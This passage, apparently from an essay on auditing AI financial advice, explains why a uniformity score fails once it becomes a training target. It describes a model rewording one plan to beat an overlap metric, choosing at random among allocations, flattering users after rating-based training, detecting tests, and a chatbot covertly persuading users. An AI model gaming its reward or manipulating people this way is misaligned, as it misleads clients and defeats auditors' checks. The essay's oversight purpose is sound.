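### When variety becomes a training target

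A developer embarrassed by uniform answers might train the model to vary them. The simplest way is to add a bonus to the reward signal:

reward = quality + w × (1 − similarity)

Here similarity is an answer's average overlap with the model's other answers, and w sets the size of the bonus. If the developer measures overlap in three-word shingles, the model can earn the full bonus by giving everyone the same plan in different words.

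Rewarding variety in the recommendation itself would stop this trick but allow others. A model that chose at random among ten stock allocations, from 76% to 85%, would have an effective number of 10 without telling the retiree to pay the hospital first. A model could also list many options without choosing one, as some models did when asked for a metaphor about time. Even real variety can fail to improve replies. Kumar and colleagues trained a model to imitate the range of human replies, and raters usually preferred the original model.

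OpenAI's experience with user ratings shows that a useful measure can become harmful when a model is trained on it. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but rewarding the model for good ratings was probably one reason it flattered users. A uniformity score could lose its value in a similar way. As long as nobody trains on it, a change in the score may reveal a change in the advice. Once a model has learned to produce a good score, the auditor can no longer use the score to tell tailored plans from one plan reworded many times.

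A developer should therefore keep the auditor's measure out of the reward signal and reward plans that suit the client. Choosing the best-scoring of 20 candidate models applies the same pressure more weakly. Rewarding the model for changing its advice in paired tests is also risky, because it might learn to mention the debt and shift the plan by a few percentage points, or to overreact to every detail.

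### Why a cheap screen is still worth running

A search for uniformity can miss all of these faults, but many faults are accidents that nobody is trying to hide. A phrase count takes little compute and needs no access to the model's training. A screen that uses real conversations also avoids models detecting a test.

The sycophantic update was an accident too. OpenAI could easily have counted how often the old and new versions validated the same users, which would have given its uneasy testers a number to support their impression.

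Screening also makes deliberate manipulation harder. Velez and colleagues kept their chatbot's arguments short and infrequent to avoid arousing suspicion, but people in the covert group were still slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that wanted a larger effect would have to raise its subject more often or argue more forcefully, and either would make the campaign easier for an auditor to find.
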